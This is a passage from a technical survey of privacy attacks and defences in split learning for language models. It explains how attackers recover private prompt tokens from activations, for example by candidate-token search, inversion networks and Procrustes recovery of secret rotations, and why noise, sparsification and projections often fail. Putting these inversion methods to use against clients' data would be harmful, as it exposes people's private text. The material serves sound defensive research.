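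To protect labels, Du and colleagues use randomised response, which reports the true label with probability *e*^ε/(*e*^ε + *L* − 1), where *L* is the number of possible labels, and a random wrong label otherwise. This works well with two sentiment labels, but if the labels were the tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary, it would report the true next token only 5.6% of the time at ε = 8.

### Bounds on reconstruction error

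Local differential privacy makes any two texts hard to tell apart, which may be more than a client needs. Maeng, Guo and colleagues (2023) argue in *Bounding the Invertibility of Privacy-preserving Instance Encoding using Fisher Information* that this requirement ruins the model, and they aim only to prevent anyone from rebuilding the input accurately. Dong and colleagues found the same problem with Laplace noise, which could not stop their inversion attacks without badly damaging the model.

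Their measure starts from how strongly the output responds to the input. If the client's layers compute Enc(*x*) and add Gaussian noise of scale σ, the Fisher information matrix is *J*ᵀ*J*/σ², where *J* is the matrix of derivatives of Enc. Large entries mean that a small change in *x* moves the output far compared with the noise. Maeng and colleagues average its diagonal over the *d* input dimensions and call the result dFIL. For an attacker whose guesses are right on average, a classical theorem, the Cramér–Rao bound, puts the mean squared error at 1/dFIL or more. Most attackers do better by using what they know about the data, so a second bound covers any attacker:

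$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\lVert \hat{x}-x\rVert^2}{d}\right] \ge \frac{1}{\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{dFIL}(x)] + \mathrm{Tr}(\mathcal{J})/d}$$

The matrix 𝒥 measures how much the attacker knows before receiving anything. If the data hardly vary, 𝒥 is large and the bound is small, because an attacker could guess well without the activations. In a test on synthetic Gaussian data, an attacker who knew the distribution violated the Cramér–Rao bound but not the second bound. On CIFAR-10 photographs, the second bound held when Maeng and colleagues added moderate noise to the images, but failed in one range when they added very little.

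They also applied the measure to split inference with DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, on SST-2, choosing the noise so that 1/dFIL was 10. When the model was split after the first block, plain noise reduced accuracy from 91% to 51%. Training the model with similar noise and a penalty that favours activations that stand out from the noise brought accuracy back to 83%. When the model was split after the fifth block, plain noise left accuracy at 90%, and the same training lowered it to 83%. Token recovery fell as 1/dFIL rose.

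The bound can be very loose when the client's layers preserve some directions of the input and shrink others. *Spectrum-Aware Bounds on Invertibility for Privacy-Enhancing Instance Encoding* (Hwang, Li and Maeng, 2026) corrects this by treating each direction separately. Suppose an attacker has no prior knowledge of a two-dimensional input, and the Fisher information is 1 in one direction and 0.01 in the other. The older bound inverts the average information, which gives a minimum error of about 2. The newer bound averages the errors in the two directions, 1 and 100, which gives 50.5. The paper also derives a bound that needs no noise, provided the layers discard some directions completely. Its bounds were tested only on images.

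With text, an attacker can identify a token even when the bound on squared error is large. If the attacker wants to recover the clipped activation itself, 1/dFIL is σ². At σ = 0.14*C*, the Cramér–Rao bound puts the total squared error over 768 dimensions at 15*C*² or more, fifteen times the squared length of the activation. At this noise level, the nearest-token attacker was still right at least 98.9% of the time, because it only has to choose from a list. The bound for arbitrary attackers does not help, because it assumes data that vary smoothly, whereas tokens are separate points. Slightly blurring the embeddings to smooth them, as Maeng and colleagues did with images, would make 𝒥 enormous and push the bound towards zero.

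## How much noise stops token recovery, and what does it cost the model?

In most published tests, noise strong enough to stop an attacker from recovering the text also ruins the model's answers. The amount of noise needed varies between tests because activations differ in size from model to model and some attackers are stronger than others. Some researchers report how much text an attacker recovered but not how the noise affected the model.

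### ActInv at five noise levels

Fan and Wang ran their ActInv attack on Qwen3-0.6B and Falcon3-1B with the first five layers on the client. The client added Gaussian noise to the activations leaving its last layer, at five strengths from 0.0001 to 1. To measure how much the noise degraded the models' replies, Fan and Wang had GPT-4o grade them from 0 to 4 on accuracy, completeness, relevance, clarity and style. The table gives results on the general questions, with quality as the average of the five grades.

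| Noise | Qwen3-0.6B, precision (%) | Qwen3-0.6B, quality | Falcon3-1B, precision (%) | Falcon3-1B, quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 99.81 | 3.16 | 96.36 | 2.47 |
| 0.001 | 99.73 | 3.14 | 95.84 | 2.45 |
| 0.01 | 99.39 | 3.07 | 95.76 | 2.15 |
| 0.1 | 94.53 | 2.64 | 95.57 | 1.98 |
| 1 | 3.63 | 0.54 | 78.72 | 0.53 |

The strongest noise made the replies useless on both Falcon and Qwen. In one example from Qwen, a user asked why some people enjoy being scared, and the reply discussed whether an investment would be profitable. The same noise stopped the attack on Qwen, but on Falcon the attacker still got 79% of the reconstructed tokens right. Results on the medical consultations were similar. At the strongest noise, precision was 4% on Qwen and 81% on Falcon, and quality was below 1 on both. On Qwen3-30B, precision on the general questions fell from 97% at a noise of 0.1 to 9% at 1,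 but Fan and Wang give no grades for that model's replies under noise.

Any useful range lies between the last two rows. In the idealised calculation for a nearest-token attacker, recovery fell from about 99% to 9% when the noise grew by a factor of 2.5. Fan and Wang's noise levels are ten times apart, so the whole transition could fall between 0.1 and 1, and a level in that gap might protect Qwen without degrading its performance too much.

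The grades are also imprecise. For Qwen, the accuracy grade rose from 2.05 to 2.49 as the noise became a hundred times stronger, so a difference of a few tenths means little. The collapse at the strongest noise is far too large to be grading error.

Token recovery can still work after noise has degraded the model's output, because the attacker's task is easier than the server's. The attacker only has to choose a token from a list, so only noise along the directions between candidates affects the choice. The server's layers process the whole noisy vector, and they weren't trained to handle noise. A client who fine-tunes the model with noise added may lose less quality, as Maeng and colleagues found with DistilBERT.

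At a noise of 0.1, the choice of attack made almost no difference. Fan and Wang compared ActInv with SipIt on shortened prompts to Qwen3-8B, scoring each attack by the average of its precision and recall. The noise reduced ActInv's score from 99.65 to 90.65 and SipIt's from 99.69 to 90.63. The two attacks search in very different ways, so the loss of about nine points probably reflects information the noise hid rather than a weakness in either search.

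### Llama-3-8B at an ε of 5,000

Dong and colleagues tested noise on Llama-3-8B, split after layer 16 of 32, using mental-health prompts as the private text. Their attacker trained T5, a network often used for translation, on about 9,500 general prompts to turn activations back into text. This attack did not need the model's weights. The researchers scored each reconstruction by how close its meaning was to the original. They measured how much the noise reduced the model's accuracy with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores about 0.25.

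The client clipped its activations at 200 and added noise from a Laplace distribution. At an ε of 5,000, the attack worked as well as without a defence, and the exam score fell only slightly. At some lower values of ε, which mean more noise, the attacker could recover the meaning of the prompts even though the model was close to useless.

An ε of 5,000 seems a weak guarantee, and the noise it required here was small. With a clipping limit of 200, the sensitivity was 2 × 200 = 400, so the Laplace scale was 400/5,000 = 0.08 and the standard deviation about 0.11. (Dong and colleagues print the ratio upside down, but their results only make sense this way round.) They chose 200 and 500 as clipping limits because the largest values in the activations fell within that range, so noise of 0.11 was unlikely to hide much. If the limit applies to each number separately, as their description suggests,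 the ε of 5,000 also covers only one number. A single token's activation in Llama-3-8B has 4,096 numbers, and adding up their ε values gives about 20 million.

The result depended heavily on the attack. The optimisation method that had recovered so much clean text from layer 16 produced nothing meaningful under Laplace noise, even at the largest ε (the least noise) that Dong and colleagues tried. A client who had tested only that attack would have concluded that very little noise was enough.

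Dong and colleagues also added Gaussian noise to the input embeddings, before the client's layers. With σ at 0.005 or below, neither the attack nor the exam score changed much. At 0.01, the exam score fell below 0.4, but the attack was almost unaffected. At 0.05 and 0.1, the attack failed, but the model scored no better than guessing.

A similarity score of 70 out of 100 is less impressive than it looks, because an earlier attack that recovered no correct tokens from Llama-2 still averaged 44. Another of their attacks reached a similarity of 72 with a token F1 of only 43. The Llama-3 results therefore show that the gist of a prompt survives the noise, but not how many of its words do.

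### The GPT-2 defence battery

Politis and Pappas tested several simple defences in *LLM-Attack Suite*, all on GPT-2 split after layer six. They fine-tuned the model with each defence in place for 20 or 100 steps, with three random seeds, on 96 Wikipedia passages. The attacker used the linear map without the beam search.

Under their rule, a defence passes only if the upper confidence limit of the attacker's recovery is at most one percentage point above the guessing baseline. This must hold with at least three seeds, and the same kind of attack must have succeeded without the defence. In this battery the baseline was zero, because the attacker's most common calibration token never appeared in the passages under attack.

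| Defence | Excess after 20 steps (points) | Excess after 100 steps (points) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.02 | 58.89 |
| Gaussian noise, σ = 15 | 2.42 | 3.69 |
| Swap 30% of tokens for near neighbours | 46.15 | 42.67 |
| Shift every activation by 15 in one direction | 63.17 | 59.00 |

Gaussian noise came close to passing but failed at both lengths of training. Part of its excess comes from using the upper confidence limit, since even a random projection that let the attacker recover nothing had an excess of 1.00 after 20 steps. That projection passed the test, but mainly by stopping the model from learning. With Gaussian noise, recovery rose from 0.3% in the first eight steps to 4.2% between steps 50 and 99.

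The shift had no effect because it moved every activation by the same small amount. Noise with σ = 15 adds a random value to each of the 768 numbers in an activation, giving a noise vector with a norm of about 416.

Swapping tokens protects only the tokens that change. If the attacker recovers 63% of tokens without a defence and the client replaces 30% of all tokens, the attacker should still recover about 44%, which is close to the observed rate. In a variant that Chen and colleagues describe, the client adds noise to a token's embedding, replaces the token with the vocabulary entry nearest to the noisy embedding, and runs that entry through its layers. The server receives noise-free activations of a slightly altered text, so the attack works as before on tokens that stay the same.

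Weaker noise had almost no effect. With σ = 0.1, average recovery on code, templated clinical notes and Wikipedia changed by at most 1.4 points, and on the clinical notes it did not change at all. With σ = 15, on longer passages and on dialogue, the same attacker did much better than in the battery:

| Text | Tokens | No noise, training (%) | No noise, inference (%) | σ = 15, training (%) | σ = 15, inference (%) |
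|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 64 | 78.32 | 79.70 | 21.55 | 26.27 |
| Code | 128 | 87.37 | 86.71 | 23.11 | 32.92 |
| Wikipedia | 64 | 81.77 | 82.50 | 9.96 | 20.82 |
| Wikipedia | 128 | 88.96 | 90.22 | 14.55 | 26.17 |
| Dialogue | 32 | 76.56 | 76.99 | 36.72 | 55.05 |

The battery's figure of a few per cent is a poor guide to dialogue, where the attack recovered more than half the tokens at inference. Some of those tokens may be repeats that an attacker could guess. Politis and Pappas give the guessing baselines for these rows only in their released files, so the table overstates leakage by an unknown amount.

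With noise, recovery was higher at inference than in training for every kind of text, while without noise the two were nearly equal. This is probably because the client's layers adapt to the noise. The defence doesn't clip the activations, so fine-tuning can make them larger, which helps both the server and the attacker. That would also explain why recovery rose during the battery's 100 steps. Without clipping, the sensitivity is also unbounded, so σ = 15 does not correspond to any ε.

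Politis and Pappas do not report the model's loss or perplexity at σ = 15, so the table shows only the benefit of the noise. In Fan and Wang's experiments, reply quality collapsed at or below the noise level at which the attack failed. GPT-2's output quality may well have collapsed here too, unless fine-tuning adapted the model to the noise.

### Why σ means little on its own

A noise scale of 0.1 was harmless in GPT-2, and the same amount on Llama-3's embeddings reduced the model to guessing. Neither number means much without the size of the vectors that received the noise. Suppose a client multiplies every activation by ten, adds noise with σ = 10, and tells the server to divide by ten. The server gets

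$$\frac{10h + 10n}{10} = h + n$$

where *n* is noise with σ = 1. Both the privacy and the model's output are the same as if the client had sent the original activations with σ = 1. The useful quantity for privacy is the distance between the activations of rival tokens, divided by σ. A simpler one to report is σ√*d* divided by the typical length of an activation with *d* numbers. At σ = 0.1 the noise vector in GPT-2 is about 2.8 long, and at σ = 15 it is about 416 long, but Politis and Pappas do not say how long the activations are.

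Clipping activations to a fixed length *C* makes σ/*C* comparable across models. DP-Forward clips activations this way, but none of the Gaussian experiments in the next table do. The recovery column gives the score without noise, then with it. For Qwen3 and Falcon3, the quality column compares the noise shown with the weakest noise tested, because Fan and Wang give no grades without noise.

| Model and place of the noise | Standard deviation | Recovery | Model quality |
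|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, after layer 6 | 0.1 | changes by at most 1.4 points | not reported |
| GPT-2, after layer 6, longer text and dialogue | 15 | 77–90% to 10–55% | not reported |
| Qwen3-0.6B, after layer 5 | 1 | 99.8% to 3.6% | 3.16 to 0.54 |
| Falcon3-1B, after layer 5 | 1 | 95.7% to 78.7% | 2.47 to 0.53 |
| Llama-3-8B, after layer 16 (Laplace) | 0.11 | similarity unchanged | small fall in exam score |
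| Llama-3-8B, input embeddings | 0.01 | similarity almost unchanged | exam score below 0.4 |
| Llama-3-8B, input embeddings | 0.05–0.1 | attack fails | guessing level |

Fan and Wang call their five noise values variances in one place and intensities in another, so the values could be variances or standard deviations. If they are variances, 0.1 corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.32. The two readings agree at a value of 1, so the ambiguity doesn't affect the most important result.

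Scale explains only part of the difference between Qwen and Falcon. Fan and Wang also measured how much an error in each client layer's output grows or shrinks when an attacker works back to the layer's input. For the normalisation layer in the first block, the error was multiplied by 7.5 in Qwen3-0.6B and by 0.33 in Falcon3-1B. The same noise would therefore hinder an attacker more on Qwen.

### Attackers who adapt to the noise

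Most of these attackers made no allowance for the noise, though the server can usually learn how much the client adds. Adapting can be very cheap. If the linear attacker adds noise of the same scale to the *N* public activations before fitting the map *W*, the average error becomes

$$\sum_i \mathbb{E}\,\lVert W(h_i+n_i)-e_i\rVert^2 = \sum_i \lVert Wh_i-e_i\rVert^2 + N\sigma^2\lVert W\rVert^2$$

The last term has the same form as the penalty in ridge regression, so an attacker who knows σ only has to raise the penalty λ by *N*σ². With the 1,024 pairs of the main GPT-2 attack and σ = 15, the increase is 230,400. The larger penalty keeps the map from relying on directions in which the activations vary much less than the noise.

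Politis and Pappas tried one adaptation of the attack, noise-aware whitening, which rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction. This may amplify directions that carry mostly noise. In one comparison, whitening raised recovery from training traffic from 11.46% to 13.67% but lowered recovery from inference traffic from 21.65% to 13.09%. A single attempt with mixed results does not show that the noise would withstand other adapted attacks.

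A stronger test would run candidate tokens through the client's layers and compare the results with the exchanged activations, as the nearest-token attacker does. The beam search in the main GPT-2 attack makes a similar comparison, and without a defence it did far better than the linear map alone. Politis and Pappas published no beam search results at σ = 15, so the 10–55% in their table is best read as a lower bound on what an attacker could recover.

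BiSR, an attack by Chen and colleagues, includes an inverter built for noisy activations. The inverter is a mixture of experts, which combines several smaller networks using a gate that weights each one according to the input. Different experts can specialise in different amounts of noise, so the attacker does not need a separate inverter for each σ. Chen and colleagues report that BiSR could still reconstruct private text when the defence was noise on the embeddings, noise on the activations, or NoPeek, which adds a training penalty to make the activations less correlated with the text. BiSR can also use the gradients during training, which noise on the activations does not cover.

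### Making the noise cheaper

Several methods try to reduce the damage that noise does to the model without weakening the privacy it provides. The client-side denoising model in Split-and-Denoise doesn't weaken privacy, because it works only on what the server sends back. But at the noise levels that Mai and colleagues favour, most of the useful output probably comes from the denoiser rather than the server's model.

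HiddenEcho corrects for noise that can grow as it passes through the server's layers. If each layer made the noise 10% larger relative to the signal, it would be nearly seven times as large after 20 layers. This kind of correction may make the model much more useful, but it does not reduce what an attacker can read at the cut, because the server has already received the noisy activations. To show a better trade-off between privacy and quality, a method like this has to report token recovery and model quality at the same σ.

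SAP puts less noise on the tokens that matter to the task. This suits tasks such as judging film reviews, where the answer depends on a few words and not on the names of people and places. It suits a medical consultation much less, because a good reply depends on the symptoms and drugs that the patient wants to hide. In language modelling, every token is also a training target, so there are few that a client could safely treat as unimportant.

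A client can also set numbers in the activation to zero at random and scale up the rest to compensate. Dong and colleagues tried this on Llama-3-8B, zeroing between 10% and 80% of the numbers at layer 16. When they zeroed 70% or more, the model's exam score was close to guessing, while the attacker's reconstructions still had a similarity above 70. As with Laplace noise, the model degraded before the attack did.

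PriPert, Fan and Wang's defence, is the most promising of these, judging by the figures in its own paper. It is based on the observation that noise hurts the attacker more in some directions than in others. Suppose the client's layers double the input in one direction and shrink it to a tenth in another. An attacker working backwards then halves any noise the client added in the first direction and multiplies any noise in the second by ten. The difference is smaller in real layers. For one attention layer in Qwen3-0.6B, working backwards multiplied random noise by about 0.9 on average, and noise in the best direction by 2.4.

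If noise is confined to a few directions, an attacker who can work out which ones can ignore them and compare the activations along the others. Such noise also provides no differential privacy, because the guarantee depends on the direction with the least noise, and the other directions have none.

The version of PriPert that Fan and Wang tested estimates how much each number in an activation affects the reconstruction, keeps some of the numbers on that basis and sets the rest to zero, without adding noise. In their tests, it worked better than aligned noise at similar reply quality. The next table compares it on the general questions with random noise and with ordinary sparsification, which zeroes the smallest numbers.

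| Defence | Qwen3-0.6B, precision (%) | Qwen3-0.6B, quality | Falcon3-1B, precision (%) | Falcon3-1B, quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise, 0.1 | 94.53 | 2.64 | 95.57 | 1.98 |
| Smallest 50% set to zero | 92.92 | 2.36 | 94.26 | 0.89 |
| PriPert, 30% set to zero | 59.88 | 3.11 | 82.89 | 2.28 |
| PriPert, 50% set to zero | 37.26 | 2.92 | 58.52 | 1.19 |
| PriPert, 70% set to zero | 17.95 | 2.63 | 32.60 | 0.89 |
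| PriPert, 90% set to zero | 3.45 | 2.34 | 7.06 | 0.48 |

On Qwen, PriPert with 70% of the numbers removed gave the same reply quality as Gaussian noise of 0.1, but the attacker's precision was 18% instead of 95%. On Falcon, the replies were already poor with half the numbers removed, and the attacker still got 59% right. PriPert also takes more client time, at 4.4 seconds per thousand tokens on a fast graphics card compared with 1.0 for Gaussian noise. Applying it only to the most sensitive tokens cuts this to about 1.2 seconds.

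These results depend heavily on which attacks were tested. With half the numbers set to zero on Qwen3-8B, PriPert lowered the score of Dong and colleagues' optimisation attack to 44.92, from 81.97 under ordinary sparsification, and that of a trained inverter to 1.91, from 18.57. Fan and Wang did not test PriPert against SipIt, the attack most likely to succeed. The numbers that PriPert keeps are exact, and the server can see which they are. An attacker with the client's weights could run each candidate token through the client's layers and compare only those numbers. The right token would match all of them, and a wrong one almost never would, because even half an activation contains hundreds of numbers.

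ActInv adapts only partly to the zeros, although Fan and Wang argue that it already does so by comparing activations by the angle between them. The calculation still uses the length of the attacker's candidate activation, which includes the numbers that the client removed. A client who adds Gaussian noise does not have this problem, because none of the numbers it sends is exact.

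## Does a random projection to fewer dimensions hide the tokens?

An attacker who knows the random projection and has a copy of the client's layers can still recover the tokens by running every candidate token through both and comparing the results with the activations the client sent. An attacker who doesn't know the projection fails to recover them, at least until it learns some of the client's text. In the one test on GPT-2, the projection also kept the model from learning much.

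### What the projection keeps

Cihangiroglu, Pegoraro and colleagues (2026), in *LightSplit*, give the standard construction. The client, or the server on its behalf, fills a *d* × *k* matrix *A* with independent standard Gaussian values and factors it as *A* = *QT*. The columns of *Q* have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another, and *T* is triangular. (This is the QR factorisation.) The client discards *T*, sets *R* = *Q*, and sends the sketch

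$$s = R^\top h$$

in place of each activation *h*. For GPT-2 with *d* = 768 and *k* = 64, this takes 49,152 multiplications per token and cuts the traffic twelvefold. Each of the 64 numbers is a weighted sum of all 768. PriPert, by contrast, sends some of the original numbers unchanged.

The server's layers still take 768 numbers as input, so the server multiplies the sketch by *R* to get *RR*ᵀ*h*, the closest point to *h* in the 64-dimensional subspace that *R* spans. The projection discards the part of *h* in the other 704 directions. If *h* has no special relation to *R*, the cosine similarity between *RR*ᵀ*h* and *h* is only about 0.29.

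Distances between activations survive much better. The Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma, from 1984, covers any *n* points and any tolerance ε. If *k* is at least a constant times ln(*n*)/ε², then with high probability every pair of points satisfies

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\frac{k}{d}\,\lVert h_i-h_j\rVert^2 \;\le\; \lVert R^\top h_i-R^\top h_j\rVert^2 \;\le\; (1+\varepsilon)\,\frac{k}{d}\,\lVert h_i-h_j\rVert^2$$

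Cihangiroglu and colleagues leave out the factor *k*/*d*, which is needed when the matrix's columns have length 1. The original width *d* affects only the scale. All distances shrink to roughly √(*k*/*d*) of their original length, which is 0.29 when going from 768 numbers to 64. Individual distances vary around that figure by about 8%. Even among 50,000 distances, the one that shrinks most should still be about two-thirds of the average projected length.

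Activations that were far apart stay relatively far apart after a random projection. This helps the server, but it also helps an attacker who identifies tokens by comparing distances.

### Why losing information does not protect the text

The case for privacy rests on two facts. The map has no inverse, since infinitely many activations produce the same sketch. And by the data-processing inequality, a sketch computed from the activation cannot contain more information about the text *x* than the activation did:

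$$I(x;s) \le I(x;h)$$

Here *I* is mutual information, the number of bits we learn about one quantity by observing another. The server cannot recover information that the client discarded.

A random projection to fewer dimensions can still carry far more information than is needed to identify a token. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 entries, so identifying one takes at most 15.6 bits, while a projection to 64 dimensions can carry 2,048 bits if each number is stored in 32 bits.

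In exact arithmetic, the two sides of the inequality are equal. Nikolaou and colleagues proved that different prompts almost always give different activations, and Fan and Wang rely on the same result for their attack. A random projection merges two different activations only if their difference is exactly perpendicular to every column of *R*, which has probability zero. There are only finitely many texts of a given length, so each one almost surely gets its own sketch. This holds even if the client sends only one number per token.

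A small change to SipIt lets an attacker exploit this without reconstructing the activation. The modified attack multiplies each candidate token's activation by *R*ᵀ and keeps the token whose sketch matches the one the client sent. The projection adds about 2.5 billion multiplications per position, which a graphics card performs in a fraction of a second.

The attack should also tolerate small differences between the public copy and the client's fine-tuned layers, because the projection shrinks those differences by roughly the same factor as the distances between tokens. Given the variation above, the attack should normally still pick the right token if the difference is less than about half the distance from that token to the nearest other one.

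Kurilenko (2026), in *SHARD*, warns against the same mistake in search engines that store documents as vectors. A decoder whose output must lie in the projected subspace has an error at least as large as the discarded part of the vector. But an attacker can output any text, so this minimum error does not limit how much text leaks.

### How coarse the message would have to be

A message leaves its token ambiguous only if other tokens produce the same message, or one so close that other errors could explain the difference. Rounding to 32 bits is much too fine to cause this. Even if the client rounds as coarsely as it can, sending only the sign of each of the 64 numbers, the message still has 64 bits, four times as many as it takes to identify a token. Two activations at an angle of θ degrees agree on any one sign with probability 1 − θ/180. Perpendicular activations therefore agree on all 64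 signs with probability about 2⁻⁶⁴, so a collision is very unlikely even with 50,000 other tokens. Activations only 2 degrees apart would agree on all 64 signs about half the time.

Activations in real models tend to share a large common component, which brings them closer together than perpendicular vectors, so coarse rounding would merge more tokens than this calculation suggests. Coarse rounding would also harm the model. *Separating Measurement Failures from Defence Failures in Split Language-Model Privacy* (Politis and Pappas, 2026) describes a pilot of seven defences based on rounding and noise. Rounding activations to one or two bits damaged the model more than the study's limit allowed. Under all seven defences, a trained classifier could still predict which of five types the next character belonged to, about 10 percentage points better than its control.

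Noise creates ambiguity more predictably, because the client can choose its size relative to the distances between candidates.

### LightSplit on images

Cihangiroglu and colleagues tested the projection on image classifiers in the two-cut arrangement. In their main setting, an activation has 4,096 numbers and the sketch has 512, 256 or 128. The server either maps the sketch back to full size with *R* or trains a small network to do it. Training for 100 passes over CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) with five clients generated 152.6 GB of traffic without compression and 4.8 GB with the strongest compression.

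The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes and was the hardest of the four datasets. The last column shows how closely the SDAR attack reconstructs CIFAR-10 images, measured by structural similarity, where 1 means an identical image. In SDAR, the server trains a substitute for the client's layers and a decoder that turns activations back into images.

| Reduction | Accuracy, fixed lift-back (%) | Accuracy, trained lift-back (%) | SDAR similarity |
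|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.5 | 59.5 | 0.83 |
| 8-fold | 52.8 | 56.5 | 0.52 |
| 16-fold | 51.9 | 54.6 | 0.46 |
| 32-fold | 51.3 | 52.5 | 0.35 |

Accuracy fell less on the easier datasets, by 3% to 6% of its original value on CIFAR-10 and by less than 2% on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures. The paper's claim that the method keeps more than 95% of the original accuracy at up to 32-fold reduction does not hold for CIFAR-100.

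The server in these tests knows *R*, and the attacks map the compressed activations back to their original dimension before running as usual, so they were partly adapted to the defence. However, one attack, UnSplit, seems to have been broken. It searches for an image and a copy of the client's layers that together reproduce the activation, but it returned plain black images, with the same error at all three compression ratios and for five other random projections. Its results therefore cannot show how much information the compression removed.

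The counting argument also works differently for photographs. A CIFAR image has 3,072 colour values of 8 bits each, or 24,576 bits. A sketch of 128 numbers carries at most 4,096 bits, a sixth of that, so it must lose some detail unless the image is highly compressible. For a GPT-2 token, the sketch has about 130 times the capacity needed.

Cihangiroglu and colleagues add a training penalty that pulls together the sketches of images from the same class, so that the server learns what a typical car looks like and less about any particular car. They accept that information about the class will leak. This trade-off would suit language modelling poorly, because the "class" at each position is the next token of the private text, so the penalty would preserve the information the client wants to hide.

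They do not claim a formal guarantee. They cite earlier work showing that random projections provide differential privacy only when the client adds noise and releases each result once, whereas split learning sends activations for the same data many times.

### The fixed projection on GPT-2

A fixed random projection from 768 numbers to 64 passed the leakage test in the *LLM-Attack Suite* battery. Politis and Pappas then extended training with this projection from 100 steps to 500, again with three random seeds.

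| | No defence | Projection to 64 numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Token recovery | 81.22–81.73% | 0.04–0.85% |
| Guessing baseline | 4.83–4.96% | 4.83–4.96% |
| Mean training cross-entropy (nats) | 4.39–4.44 | 7.42–7.75 |

The attacker was the same as in the battery and did not know about the projection. Recovery below the guessing baseline suggests that the attacker read the sketches in the wrong coordinates, and it is weak evidence about what the sketches contain.

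Cross-entropy rose by at least 3 nats, which makes perplexity 20 to 29 times higher. A model that gave every token in the vocabulary the same probability would have a loss of 10.8 nats, so this model had learned something, but probably little beyond how common each token is. A client would not want to use a model that predicts this poorly, even if it kept the tokens private.

Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Reducing Communication for Split Learning by Randomized Top-k Sparsification*, offer one reason why narrow cuts work better for image classifiers. Simply shrinking the cut preserved performance with ten classes or fewer but not with a hundred or more, because a narrow space has less room to keep the classes apart. For *n* classes whose vectors have length 1, they estimate the largest possible minimum separation as

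$$2\left(\frac{2}{n}\sqrt{\frac{k\pi}{2}}\right)^{1/(k-1)}$$

With *k* = 4, this falls from 1.59 for ten classes to 0.74 for a hundred. But with *k* = 64 it falls only from 1.95 for a hundred classes to 1.77 for GPT-2's whole vocabulary, so crowding alone is unlikely to explain the result. A more likely cause is that GPT-2's later layers had learned to use all 768 directions, and the projection removed most of them regardless of which mattered. A few hundred steps on 96 short passages may not have been enough for the layers to adapt.

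Politis and Pappas test their defence-aware attack, which models the compression step, only against maps fitted to the data, not against this projection. On Qwen and Mistral models, an attacker who collected more and more activations with known tokens recovered at most 0.5% of tokens through a projection of this kind. That attacker tried to solve for a map from projected activations back to tokens, which is the approach that the discarded directions hinder most. A candidate search avoids this problem because it runs tokens forwards through the client's layers and the projection. The closest published defence-aware test is in LightSplit, but its attacks reconstruct images, so they have no finite list of candidates to search. The projection's protection of text against an informed attacker is therefore untested, and the counting argument gives good reason to expect it to fail.

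### Keeping the map secret

A client could try to stop the candidate search by keeping the map secret. The simplest case is a rotation, in which the client multiplies each activation by a secret orthogonal matrix *Q* of full width. This loses no information and does not affect the model, provided that someone undoes it:

$$h' = hQ, \qquad h = h'Q^\top$$

If the server runs ordinary layers, it must hold the key *Q* to undo the rotation, and it then sees the original activations. The rotation therefore protects only against someone who intercepts the activations in transit. Politis and Pappas found that such an eavesdropper recovered 3.71% of tokens across three sessions, each with its own key, and 5.73% in the worst session. Those figures do not apply to a dishonest server, or to an intruder who reads the key from the server's memory.

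*Privacy from Symmetry* (Yukhimchuk, Shulga and colleagues, 2026) presents ConjFormer, a system that avoids giving the server the key. The client rotates the token embeddings, rotates the model's weights to match, and uploads the rotated weights. The server computes everything in rotated coordinates and returns a rotated result, which the client rotates back. This works exactly only because ConjFormer changes the normalisation step to scale every coordinate equally. On GPT-2 models and Llama 3.2 1B, perplexity after fine-tuning on medical abstracts was at most 0.4% higher than for the original architecture. The right token was among the attacker's ten best guesses for over 35% of positions without the rotation and at most 1.3% with it.

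The client has to fine-tune the whole model itself and keep the fine-tuned embedding table private. Many clients turn to split learning because they can't do this. The fine-tuning is also part of the protection. A rotation leaves every vector's length unchanged, and tokens have distinctive embedding lengths, so Yukhimchuk and colleagues could use the public embedding table to match lengths to tokens almost perfectly. The server can also work out the rotation by comparing the rotated weights with the public ones. This attack did little better than random guessing once the weights had moved far enough from the public release, and the researchers chose a high learning rate to move them. Chen and colleagues found that ordinary fine-tuning changes the weights much less.

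A rotation also preserves distances between vectors and leaves repeated tokens visible. If the client sends only rotated embeddings with no position information added, every occurrence of a word produces the same vector, and the server can count how often each vector appears, as one would to break a substitution cipher. A secret random projection hides somewhat more because it only approximately preserves lengths and distances, but repeated tokens still produce identical vectors.

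### How much known text breaks the secret

An attacker who knows some of the client's text can solve for the map. The attacker collects pairs made of an original vector *x* and its rotated version *y*, and looks for the orthogonal matrix that fits them best:

$$\min_{Q^\top Q = I}\ \sum_{i=1}^{m}\lVert Qx_i-y_i\rVert^2$$

Finding the rotation *Q* from known vectors *x*ᵢ and their rotated versions *y*ᵢ is the orthogonal Procrustes problem. Its exact solution is *Q* = *UV*ᵀ, where *UΣV*ᵀ is the singular value decomposition of the sum of *y*ᵢ*x*ᵢᵀ. When the known vectors span the whole space, this recovers the rotation exactly. *Breaching Euclidean Distance-Preserving Data Perturbation Using Few Known Inputs* described this attack in 2009. The attacker first works out which rotated records match the known ones, then picks at random from the orthogonal matrices consistent with those matches.

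An attacker can often succeed with only partial knowledge of the map. Kurilenko tested the attack on 192-dimensional passage embeddings under a secret rotation. In one test, the attacker looked for each target among 10,000 documents. In the other, the attacker searched a reference collection of about 100,000 paragraphs, which included the targets, for the exact paragraph.

| Known pairs | Cosine similarity to the true vector | Right document ranked first (%) | Exact paragraph found (%) |
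|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| 50 | 0.38 | 72.2 | 53.5 |
| 100 | 0.62 | 100.0 | 99.8 |
| 192 | 1.00 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

With 100 pairs, about half the width, the reconstructed vectors were still far from the originals, but close enough for the attacker to identify nearly every document from the list.

In a language model, every token the attacker knows supplies a pair. Politis and Pappas estimate that on a 27-billion-parameter model with activations 5,120 numbers wide, an attacker needed about 258 known tokens to recover half of the others when the model was split after the first layer, 356 after the fourth, and 618 after the eighth. These counts are about 5% to 12% of the activation width. A standard letter template or a fixed set of instructions at the start of every conversation could easily supply 258 tokens.

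At inference with a single cut, the server may not need any such text. Fan and Wang point out that the server generates the reply, so it already has those tokens, and the client sends back an activation for nearly every one. A 300-token reply would give the server about 300 known token-activation pairs that it could use to attack the prompt. The two-cut arrangement removes this source because the client chooses the reply tokens itself.

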